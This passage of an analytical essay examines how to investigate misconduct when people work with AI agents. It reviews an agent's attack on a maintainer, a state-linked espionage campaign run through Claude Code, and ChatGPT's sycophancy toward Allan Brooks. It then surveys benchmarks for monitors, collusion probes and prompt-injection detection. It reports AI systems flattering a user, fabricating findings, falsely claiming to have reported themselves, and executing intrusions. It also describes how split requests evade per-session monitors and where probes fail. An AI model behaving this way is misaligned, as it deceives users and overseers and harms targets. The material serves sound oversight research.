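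These odds are one well-informed victim's judgement, but they can illustrate how much a missing record could matter. If we exclude the possibility of an impostor, the odds of autonomy against direction are 75 to 20. Suppose investigators obtained every message the operator had sent to the agent, and that such a log would reveal an instruction 95% of the time if there had been one. If they found no instruction, the 20 would fall to 5% of its value, or 1, and the odds would become 75 to 1 in favour of autonomy.

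An incomplete log is much weaker evidence. The operator said they rotated models so that no single company would see the full picture. If three providers had each handled a third of the messages, one provider's log would reveal an instruction only about 32% of the time. A log supplied by the operator would be even weaker evidence if a guilty operator would delete the instruction four times out of five.

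| Log examined | Chance of revealing an instruction, if there was one | Odds of autonomy if none appears | Probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75 to 20 | 79% |
| Operator's own copy | 19% | 75 to 16.2 | 82% |
| One of three providers | 32% | 75 to 13.7 | 85% |
| Complete and untampered | 95% | 75 to 1 | 99% |

Logs from the providers would also rule out an impostor, because their servers would have recorded a model generating the post. If the logs could not do so, the odds of the three explanations would be 75 to 1 to 5, and the probability of autonomy would be about 93%.

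The calculation works only if everyone agrees on what counts as an instruction. A message saying "you respond, dont ask me", sent an hour before the attack, could not be counted on either side. Even with a complete log, the investigators would have to decide what the operator meant.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In the second case, the operators' intent is much clearer. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A spokesman for China's foreign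 ministry replied that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

This was laundering, although the operators hid their purpose from the model and its provider rather than from an employer, as the clerk does. Each task they gave Claude appeared legitimate on its own. The combination was anomalous, but only someone who could see many sessions together could have noticed it.

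Anthropic had that view, and it says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. A clerk who rigs one tender a quarter would not produce the sustained activity that exposed these operators.

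The company estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to approve the move from surveying a target to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen login details, and decide which data to take.

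None of those percentages measures blame. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At the upper end of each range, the human share of the time is about 4% and 5%. The human share is 100% if we count approvals of the most serious steps instead. A person can do little of the work and still be to blame, as when someone hires a burglar and tells him which house to enter.

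Like Rathbun's 59 hours, the speed of the requests is limited evidence of autonomy. No person can type several requests a second, but an ordinary script can send them that fast. The operators had built software that divided the campaign into tasks, tracked its progress and adapted later requests to what Claude had found, so some of the apparent autonomy may reflect decisions people made when they wrote it. Anthropic has better evidence that the model was doing analysis, because large amounts of data went in and comparatively little text came out. A person asking for explanations would have put in little text and received much more.

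Outside experts criticised the report soon after it appeared. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, digital traces that help defenders recognise an attack. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, who refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, meaning that AI companies were using the incident to obtain rules that would favour them.

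Some critics also argued that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help. That argument was about the agents of 2025 and would carry less weight today. The complaint about evidence holds up better. Anthropic sells the model, held the logs and calculated the percentages, and it stood to gain from an account in which its product was both dangerous and useful for defence. However, it also had something to lose by admitting that spies had used its product successfully.

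Publishing indicators of compromise would have helped other organisations check for intrusions and perhaps test the link to China, but not test the 80 to 90% figure. To test that figure, an independent auditor would need the request logs and a definition of one unit of tactical work, which the report does not give.

Even a full audit of the logs would leave gaps, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. The operators' software tracked each attack elsewhere, and any orders from their superiors were presumably elsewhere too. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, so it could not follow the campaign to its end.

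The logs also contained false claims by Claude, which frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator who counted successes from Claude's summaries would have exaggerated the harm. Records from the targets' own systems are better evidence, just as a supplier's phone records would be better evidence than an agent's claim that it called for a reference.

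### Nineteen days with ChatGPT

The case of Allan Brooks involved a shared false belief, not misconduct. Brooks broke no apparent rule and sincerely reported what he took to be a security emergency. He kept the transcript, so investigators can trace how he and a chatbot influenced each other day by day. They would want the same kind of record when investigating mutual drift at work.

Brooks was a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT about it. Within 36 messages the chatbot was comparing him to some of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs what followed.

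| Date | What Brooks did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Suggested that numbers might change over time | Praised the idea and proposed a manifesto |
| 8 May | Asked where else the theory might apply | Called it worth patenting and proposed code-breaking |
| 13 May | Asked whether this was all role-play | Insisted that the discovery was real |
| 15 May | Warned security agencies that their codes were unsafe | Had urged him to do so, and prepared the documents |
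| 17 May | Worried about what he had revealed | Said that surveillance of him was now probable |
| 19 May | Reported that his brother thought he was manic | Explained why his brother was mistaken |
| 24 May | Brought in criticism from another chatbot | Defended the theory, then conceded that it was false |

Brooks and ChatGPT influenced each other, but they contributed different things. Brooks supplied the original idea, told ChatGPT that he had always felt destined for something greater, and kept asking what else the theory could do. ChatGPT proposed most of the actions, including the patent, the warnings and a new job title for his LinkedIn profile. Four friends also gave him some encouragement by responding enthusiastically to early screenshots.

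Brooks doubted the theory throughout. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf against OpenAI, alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. The repetition was a warning sign, because people seldom keep asking a question after they get a convincing answer. A monitor that treated a user's scepticism as a safeguard would have counted the same requests as evidence of safety.

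He also asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a second opinion. In mid-May, Gemini told him that if the theory worked, he would have a mind almost without precedent. He later realised that his questions had been leading, so on 24 May he opened a new chat and described the theory as a neutral hypothetical. This time Gemini put the chance that such a discovery was real at close to zero. He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other before he accepted that the theory was false.

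This is only one comparison, and the questions differed in more than tone, but the answer seems to have changed with the user's stated view. The complaint describes the successful consultation and omits the failed one. Someone who read only the complaint might conclude that asking a second chatbot is a dependable check, but Milton's account suggests that its reliability depends on how the user asks.

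Brooks's brother, colleagues and children noticed that something was wrong, but none of them could see the conversation. OpenAI could have seen it, and the complaint alleges that its systems never stopped any of it. After Brooks wrote to the company, a support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Most of the replies were generic or did not address his concerns, such as advice on personalisation settings, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

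### Classifiers run after the event

The researcher in that headline is Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. He studied the full transcript, more than a million words, and ran a set of classifiers on ChatGPT's side of it. A classifier is a program that labels text, in this case for behaviour that might reinforce a delusion. OpenAI had developed these classifiers with MIT and released them publicly earlier in 2025, as Futurism reported. In one conversation of more than 200 ChatGPT messages, they flagged the following shares:

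| Behaviour | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Excessive validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

The rates in Adler's chart varied between conversations. The chart does not include rates for ordinary users, and without them nobody can set a sensible threshold. A conversation at 83% should stand out within a few dozen messages if the classifier for validation flags 20% of messages in a normal chat, but it would stand out much less if the classifier normally flags 70%. The study of 19 chat histories by Moore and colleagues also lacked rates for ordinary users.

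The number of users makes the threshold more important. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis, mania or acute suicidal thinking. If a monitor identified 80% of those people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, each week it would flag about 448,000 people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. That would be a poor basis for locking accounts or sending transcripts to human reviewers. It might be good enough for one of Adler's suggestions, nudging people to end a long session and start a new one, because a mistaken nudge barely inconveniences the user.

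Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the excessive validation, but that the signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. Futurism was more cautious, noting that the company had not said whether it was using them. We can't tell from the transcript whether OpenAI never ran the classifiers and so missed a warning it could have had, or ran them and ignored the warning.

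Classifiers of this kind also cannot show what would have happened with a less agreeable model. They measured only ChatGPT's messages, not what Brooks brought to the conversation. His suit is now one of several that the Superior Court of California is handling together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton wrote in March 2026, so the complaint gives only Brooks's side. The company told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

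The transcript also describes events that never happened. After Brooks stopped believing in the theory, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the session was marked for human review, but it had no ability to do either. Adler knew how the company's systems worked, yet he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature.

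ChatGPT's confession needs similar caution, because a sycophantic model that agrees with a man who thinks he is a genius will also agree with him when he thinks he has been deceived. ChatGPT wrote that it had reinforced a false narrative, and it described its own misconduct in documents with titles such as "gaslighting log". Brooks approached lawyers with these reports, and the complaint presents the confession as an acknowledgement by both the chatbot and OpenAI. The dated messages from earlier in May are much stronger evidence of what ChatGPT did than its later description of them.

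### What the missing records would settle

In each case, an important record was missing or remained with one party.

| Case | Missing record | Likely holder | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathbun | Operator's messages to the agent | Operator and model providers | Whether the operator ordered or approved the attack | What a vague message meant |
| Rathbun | Dated history of SOUL.md | Operator | Who wrote the combative lines | Whether those lines caused the attack |
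| Espionage | Full request logs | Anthropic | How much Claude did between human decisions | Who directed the operators |
| Espionage | Operators' software and communications | The operators | Who planned the campaign and how much they had scripted | Little about blame |
| Brooks | Classifier results from May 2025, if any | OpenAI | Whether the company had a warning | Whether acting on it would have helped |
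| Brooks | Memory entries and model version for each day | OpenAI | What information shaped the replies | Whether he would have believed a less agreeable chatbot |

More logging would help most in the Rathbun case, where one complete file could move the odds from 75:20 to 75:1. In the espionage case, it would mainly make the estimate of Claude's share of the work more precise. People selected the targets and approved the break-ins, so their responsibility would be much the same if Claude had done 60% of the work instead of 90%.

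Brooks had the entire conversation, and the main uncertainty is what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently. An investigator could replay his messages to a different model, or to the same one with its memory turned off. The second test would be especially useful because ChatGPT had gained a much larger memory of users' past chats in April. But either replay would become unrealistic as soon as the new replies differed from the old ones, because Brooks would have answered them differently. A complete log is therefore less decisive for mutual drift than for a dispute about whether somebody gave an order.

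People with a stake in how blame is divided hold most of these records, and the records may not last. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account so that the public record would survive, but he had no similar way to preserve what was on the operator's computer or the model providers' servers. An employer can avoid this problem by copying instructions, file histories and tool calls to a place where neither the clerk nor her agent can alter them.

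The copies should separate the agent's actions from its descriptions of them. MJ Rathbun claimed to have deployed itself, Claude reported stolen passwords that did not work, and ChatGPT described an internal investigation that did not exist. If the clerk's agent says it wrote to two referees, the mail server's records can show whether it sent two messages.

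## Tests of detectors on recorded traces

An employer that copies its logs to a safe place still needs software to find misconduct in them. Researchers test such detectors on traces, which are step-by-step records of episodes for which they already know the right answer. Several sets of traces from 2026 cover parts of the problem, such as tracing a fault to a person or machine, or noticing a harmful goal spread over many requests.

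### Household tasks with injected faults

In August 2026, Zuniga and colleagues released TRACE, a set of 1,918 recordings of household tasks, each with one injected fault. Every step of a recording has entries on five layers, and each type of fault belongs to one layer.

| Layer | What it records | Injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where objects are | An object moves without warning |
| Observation | What the agent perceives | The agent mistakes one object for another |
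| Decision | What the agent chooses to do | The agent repeats itself or acts wrongly for ten steps |
| Rules | Which actions the system allows | A new rule, such as a ban on opening the fridge |
| Control | Who is in charge | A scripted human takes over for three to eight steps |

A fault can show up long after it begins. In one trace, a rule locks the fridge at step 13, but the agent first tries to open it at step 20 and tries again at step 23. The detector has to identify the affected layer, the responsible actor, which of ten possible causes applies, and the step where the fault began. The actor can be the human, the AI agent, automation or the policy layer, which imposes rules.

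The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Six kinds of model scored about 0.70 for the layer, 0.85 for the actor and 0.49 for the cause, while random guessing would score about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10. The model with the smallest timing error missed the starting step by about four steps on average, and came within one step in 52% of traces.

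Earlier scores were higher because of a leak. The injection software left the field for object changes blank until the faulty step, so a detector could find that step by looking for the field's first entry. Zuniga and colleagues blanked the whole field and retested one of the models.

| Task | With the leak | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected layer (macro-F1) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Responsible actor (macro-F1) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
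| Cause (macro-F1) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Exact starting step | 98% | 22% |

The score for the actor hardly changed, perhaps because the detectors still had a second clue, a field that names who acted at each step. According to the paper, this field names the automatic controller on normal steps and one of the four actors where the fault enters. The detectors did not score perfectly, so the field cannot reveal every answer, but 0.85 probably overstates how well they could identify who was responsible from behaviour alone.

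The human takeovers are especially easy to recognise, because the scripted person visibly departs from the task and then explicitly hands back control. They are also not misconduct, since the scripted person breaks no rule and has nothing to gain, and in real systems people often take over to correct a machine. A clerk who launders a decision instead leaves the agent in control and keeps her own part small. Each trace also has exactly one responsible actor, so TRACE cannot test whether a detector recognises that two parties caused something together.

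### Finding where harm begins in a conversation

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues comes closer to testing for laundering. In some of its roughly 6,200 traces, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent from outside, for example in an email it opens. The researchers tested 17 monitors, most of them language models that scored messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the monitors, all using Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The window columns give the share of harmful traces in which the first alarm came inside the harm window, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless traces.

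| What the monitor judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: alarm in window | Outside instruction: AUC | Outside instruction: alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, alone | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | None within the limit |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
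| Suspicious passages that a first model has picked out | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

AUC gives a monitor credit for an alarm anywhere in a harmful trace, so it doesn't reflect errors in timing. The last two monitors separate harmful traces from harmless ones very well, but with split requests at most half of their first alarms come between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Nearly all the others come too early, often at a preparatory step that does no harm itself. The window figures are also inflated, since the researchers chose each threshold on the same traces that they scored. Choosing it on separate traces lowered the results for split requests by about 12 percentage points on average.

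Timing is easier with outside instructions because nothing suspicious happens until the instruction arrives. But the monitor that judges the whole conversation does no better than guessing. The harmless traces contain the same malicious text, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor has to check how the agent responds.

An early alarm can be useful when the question is who was responsible. The monitor that judged the whole conversation often raised its alarm at the user's message just before the agent first committed to something harmful. The benchmark counts this alarm as too early, but an investigator would want to see that message. In the clerk's case, the relevant act is a change of settings two days earlier. A test of human-agent pairs therefore needs two starting points, one for the person's first improper act and one for the agent's.

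Refusals raise a similar problem. The researchers copied harmful traces and changed each copy so that the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. An employer might still want to know that a clerk had asked the agent to help with fraud, as long as the alarm described it as an attempt.

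The data have weaknesses too. Language models marked where harm began in the split requests, and two models that marked the same 40 traces chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. The user is guilty in every trace with split requests, so a monitor that always blamed the user would judge the user correctly in all of them.

### Reading a user's sessions together

The clerk signed her twelve waivers over a spring, so a monitor that examines one session at a time might find nothing unusual. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three ways of monitoring a series of sessions. The paper's benchmark, released in April, has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which look suspicious, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by a request to approve one more thing. In a harder set of attacks, fewer sessions look wrong on their own. Claude Sonnet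 4.6 made every judgement.

| How the monitor read the sessions | Attacks caught | Attacks caught, harder set | Ordinary work flagged | Suspicious-looking work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

In 12 of the harder attacks, the monitor that read one session at a time found nothing wrong in any session. The monitor that read all the sessions together caught five of the 12, and the one that read selected entries caught six. But the monitor that read everything missed six other attacks that were visible in a single session, apparently because so much harmless work surrounded them. The text fit easily within the model's capacity, with even the longest log filling only about 15% of it.

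The results favour the selected entries, but the numbers are small. On the harder set, the model caught seven attacks with the selected entries that it missed with the full log, and missed one that it caught with the full log. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. It is unclear whether selection caused the improvement. Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, so a 50-entry buffer could have held them all if each message took one entry. The method also merged similar messages, changed their order and gave the model different instructions, and these changes may have mattered more than leaving anything out.

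Reading each log once took about 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) for the 54 scenarios, or about 51,000 per scenario. A monitor that reads the log only at the end may be too late to stop a payment. If it instead reread the growing log after each of 26 equally long messages, it would process about 13.5 times as much text. A buffer of fixed size limits this growth, and software can save work by reusing its calculations for the unchanged opening of a text. But in Azarafrooz's test, the buffer's order changed so often that on average only 44% of it was reusable from one check to the next.

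Employers may find the drop in false alarms more useful than the extra detections. But even the best method flagged three of the 14 innocent scenarios that looked suspicious, and many honest clerks produce long runs of routine approvals.

### Comparing an agent's work with its purpose

A monitor can also check whether the agent is doing the job its owner gave it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (November 2026), describes a monitor that first writes an intent profile. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must not do. It draws on company policy, the agent's role and the agent's own configuration, in that order of priority if they conflict.

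In one test, a language model sorted 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents into four classes: legitimate, out of scope, deliberate misuse of the agent for another purpose, and outright attack. Given only the request and its context, the model had a macro-F1 of 43%. Adding the raw policies and configuration raised the score to 45%. Replacing them with the profile raised it from 45% to 79%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 39 percentage points.

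Most of the improvement came from out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. Without a profile, the model usually classified these requests as legitimate, because they contain no sign of an attack and are wrong only in being outside the agent's job. Some laundering requests are similar. For example, asking an agent to rank suppliers by distance is harmless in general but may be outside a purchasing agent's job.

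The test may overstate how well the method works, because the labels depend on the same three sources of purpose that the profile summarises. The same model, MAI-Thinking-1, also screened the samples and produced the profiles, so the profiles may fit the samples that passed unusually well. In a manual check of 100 samples, reviewers agreed with 98% of the labels.

A second test used 10,536 recorded runs of agents in simulated workplaces. In 2,480 of them, an instruction hidden in outside content made the agent do something its user had not asked for. The monitor had to separate these from the other runs, nearly all of which contained failed attacks.

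| What the monitor knew besides the run | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 65% | 70% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.90 | 68% | 91% |
| The agent's intent profile | 0.95 | 76% | 93% |
| The user's request, treated as the authorised goal (AlignmentCheck) | 0.91 | 96% | 91% |

Precision and recall here use a fixed cut-off of 0.5. At that setting, they imply that AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that Copty and colleagues adapted, flagged about 1% of the runs without a successful attack, while the profile monitor flagged about 9%. The profile monitor's higher AUC suggests that it would do better with a different cut-off. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack at all, so neither percentage shows how often a monitor would flag an honest user.

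AlignmentCheck would be a poor monitor for laundering because it checks whether the agent did what the user wanted. If the clerk wants her brother-in-law's firm to win and the agent puts it first, the agent has done what she wanted, and AlignmentCheck would find no problem. A profile gives the monitor a standard that does not depend on her wishes. The recorded runs did not test this advantage because every user in them is treated as trusted.

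The profile also has to come from documents that the operator cannot change. Copty and colleagues assume that all three sources are authentic, but a clerk who can edit her agent's configuration could write part of the standard used to judge the agent. Even a profile based only on company policy would have to include the purpose of the exception for small orders, or it would not flag her change to the ownership check.

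### Combining readings from inside several models

Monitors that read conversations depend on what the participants write down. Some researchers instead examine activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used them to look for collusion among AI agents. Their training data came from simulated committees of four agents, some of which had secret instructions to steer the vote. The method works as follows:

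1. Record each agent's activations, and label each agent as colluding or honest.
2. Train a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups.
3. In a new episode, give each agent a score, s = z · d, where z is its activations and d is that direction. A higher score means that the agent looks more like a colluder inside.
4. Combine the scores into one number for the whole group, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.

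Suppose the four agents score 2.1, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.2. The simplest rule takes the highest score, 2.1. A second rule assumes there are two colluders and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 1.95 − (−0.05) = 2. A third feeds the average, the range, the variance and the difference from the second rule into another classifier. Two more rules use the full activations, either alongside the scores or in place of them, and one of these rules measures how similar the agents are to one another.

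The difference S between the top and bottom pairs can be converted into a likelihood ratio. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they are e^(S²/2σ²) times as likely under the best-fitting pair of colluders as under no collusion. With S = 2 and σ = 1, the ratio is about 7.4. This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the pair is chosen after the scores are known.

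Rose and colleagues argue that probably no single rule for combining agents' scores is best for every group. Taking the highest score works well if one agent gives a strong signal, while averaging works better if several agents each give a weak one. No rule was consistently best in their tests.

The researchers trained the probes on committee data and tested them on blackjack games in which two agents passed hidden signals through their table talk. The best rule for each of four models reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the conversations and examples from the committee data, identified 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions. In one set of these episodes, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases, so reading the conversations would not have helped much either.

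### What the probes detect

In the committee data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in November with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. They added agents that refused to take part after receiving the same instruction and a note that they had declined.

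A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues was no better than guessing at distinguishing colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The researchers then trained a stronger probe, with refusers included as examples of honest agents. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. The probe had mostly relied on that text, although removing text also gives a probe input unlike anything in its training, which may explain part of the fall.

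The usual tests can also mislead if the detector scores an episode after the vote, because the result reveals the collusion. A rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option then reaches an AUC of 0.99, but it detects nothing before the vote. Comparisons with monitors that read text can also be unfair. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's chosen option before the vote. At a 1% false positive rate, the stronger probe caught 86% of attempts, while the best reader of the agents' public positions that the researchers could build caught 5%, mainly because the public record contained so little evidence.

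Activations do seem to contain some information about the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instructions removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73. A version trained further on honest groups caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate.

These findings also apply to the clerk. Many honest employees have a relative who owns a business, and many receive the same careless advice from an agent. If every guilty pair in the training data had a motive and no innocent pair did, a detector would learn to flag the motive. It would then flag an employee who declared the family tie and ran a fair tender.

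### When one partner is human

The method needs activations from every member of the group, and a human partner has none to record. The employer can see the clerk's messages, settings and approvals, but it has no numerical record of her thinking. It could read the agent's activations, but only if it can run the model itself or the provider allows access. In laundering, even these activations may show nothing, because the agent does not know about the brother-in-law and has no collusive goal. In steering, the agent may sincerely give bad advice.

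The methods for combining evidence are easier to reuse than the probes, because they work with any numerical score. A monitor could score the clerk's approvals and the agent's advice separately, then combine the two. It would have to account for any dependence between the scores that arises without misconduct, since the simple formulas assume independence.

Rose and colleagues also describe a way to combine evidence over time, which addresses the growth in false alarms when a monitor keeps testing the same pair. Each week, it converts the p-value, p, into a multiplier:

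F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

For an innocent pair, the weekly multiplier averages no more than 1. The monitor starts a running product at 1, updates it with each week's multiplier, and raises an alarm if it reaches 100. A week with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.64, and a week with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45. Starting from 1, three weeks in a row at p = 0.01 bring the product to about 88, and a fourth brings it to about 392. If each week's p-value is valid given the weeks before it, the chance that an innocent pair ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. Among 10,000 innocent pairs, that still allows up to 100 false alarms on average.

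### A test for human-agent pairs

A better test would use real people. Participants could play purchasing clerks in a simulated company and handle 40 orders over several weeks with an ordinary AI agent. The purchases would be simulated, but participants would earn real bonuses. For each form of misconduct, the test would include honest pairs that face the same circumstances.

| Type of episode | Pairs with misconduct | Matched honest pairs |
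|---|---|---|
| Laundering | The clerk earns a secret bonus if one supplier wins, and gets the agent to favour it | The clerk has the same bonus and settings but runs a fair tender |
| Steering | The agent recommends waiving a required certificate, and the clerk agrees | The agent gives the same advice, and the clerk rejects it |
| Mutual drift | Checks become shorter over the weeks as each party adapts to the other | Checks become equally short because the company relaxes its rules |
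| One party alone | The clerk or the agent breaks a rule without any contribution from the other | The same orders, handled correctly |

In the laundering episodes, clerks should decide for themselves whether to cheat, as the agents did in the free-choice experiment by Mohsin and Rahman. A detector then can't succeed by identifying who had a motive. The clerks who cheat may differ from the others in irrelevant ways, such as working faster, so the test should also assign roles at random in some episodes. The honest pairs need real deadlines too, so that urgent requests and skipped checks sometimes coincide for good reasons.

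For steering, the researchers would have to instruct the agent to give the bad advice. They should remove that instruction from the detector's input records, along with any field that their software fills in differently for guilty pairs. The detector should classify each episode before the tender result appears, and the test episodes should use suppliers and wording that were not in the detector's training data.

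Researchers should run the same test on four versions of the detector. One would use only the clerk's records, one only the agent's, one both sets, and one only simple counts, such as the number and length of messages. If the version with both sets of records does no better than the best of the others, there is no reason to monitor the pair as a unit. The detector may do better on laundering than on drift, so researchers should report results for each form of misconduct separately. With 200 guilty pairs for each form, the margin of error for recall would be at most about 7 percentage points.

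The main score for a detector would be recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, since misconduct is rare. Showing that the false positive rate is below about 1% takes about 300 honest pairs without a single false alarm, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Paying so many people for weeks of work would be expensive, so language models could play most of the honest clerks. Results for the real participants should then appear separately, in case the detector has only learned to recognise simulated people.

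**Onset.** Each episode needs a starting point for each party that acted improperly. In the laundering case, the clerk's would be the change of settings and the agent's the biased ranking. For drift, a window could open with the first order that had fewer checks than the written rules require, and close when an improper payment leaves the company. The results would give the number of alarms before, during and after the window, and how much money had left the company by then.

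**Attribution.** To test attribution separately from detection, the researchers would tell the detector that every episode contains misconduct. It would assess the clerk's contribution and the agent's separately, so that "both" is a possible answer. The researchers would know which party they had instructed, and could check the less certain labels by counterfactual replay. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because if two thirds of the episodes were laundering, a detector that always blamed the clerk would be right at least two thirds of the time, but it would blame every steered clerk for her agent's advice.

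## Dividing responsibility between the person and the agent

If a detector correctly reports that both the clerk and her agent contributed to a bad order, the employer still has to settle causal contribution, blame and legal liability. Causal contribution is how much each party's conduct raised the chance of harm. Blame is how much reproach someone deserves, given what they knew and could have done. Legal liability is whether a court can punish someone or make them pay. The answers can differ, since a clerk who made every required check may have helped to cause a loss without deserving any blame, and her employer may have to pay for it anyway. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm by AI agents, recommends a similar separation because each finding needs different evidence.

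### Replaying an episode with one party replaced

To measure causal contribution with counterfactual replay, an investigator needs a reference person and a reference agent to stand in for the real ones. The reference person might be a colleague with ordinary habits, and the reference agent a fresh one on default settings. Suppose the investigator runs all four combinations many times and finds these (invented) rates of harm:

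| | Reference agent | This agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person | 2% | 8% |
| This person | 10% | 60% |

This person alone adds 8 percentage points to the 2% baseline, and this agent alone adds 6. If their effects added up, the pair would cause harm in 2 + 8 + 6 = 16% of runs. The pair actually causes harm in 60% of runs. The other 60 − 16 = 44 points are the interaction, an increase that appears only when this person works with this agent.

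A common way to divide the total is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

| Order | Person adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person joins first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Agent joins first | 60 − 8 = 52 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Average | 30 | 28 |

Each party's share is its own separate effect plus half of the interaction, which gives 30 points (8 + 22) for one and 28 points (6 + 22) for the other. Together, the shares equal the whole 58-point increase over the baseline.

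The four rates don't require an even split, since they fit any share for the person between 8 and 52 points equally well. The even split comes from a rule called symmetry, which gives equal shares to parties that contribute equally. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, list it among the properties that make the Shapley value fair. But if the clerk had tried three agents and kept the one that skipped checks, her employer might reasonably assign all 44 points to her. If the provider had known about the weakness and released the agent anyway, the employer might assign most of them to the provider. More replays would measure the 44 points more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide them. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) similarly concludes that no method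 of assigning blame is best in general, because the properties people want from such a method conflict.

Telling which party's share is larger also takes many replays. In a pair, the interaction cancels out of the comparison, so the 2-point gap between the shares is the difference between the 10% and the 8%. With 100 runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points on the interaction and 8 on the gap. The investigator could be confident that the combination mattered but not that the person contributed more. Reducing the margin on the gap to 2 points would take nearly 1,600 runs of each combination.

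### Joint effects that simple tests miscount

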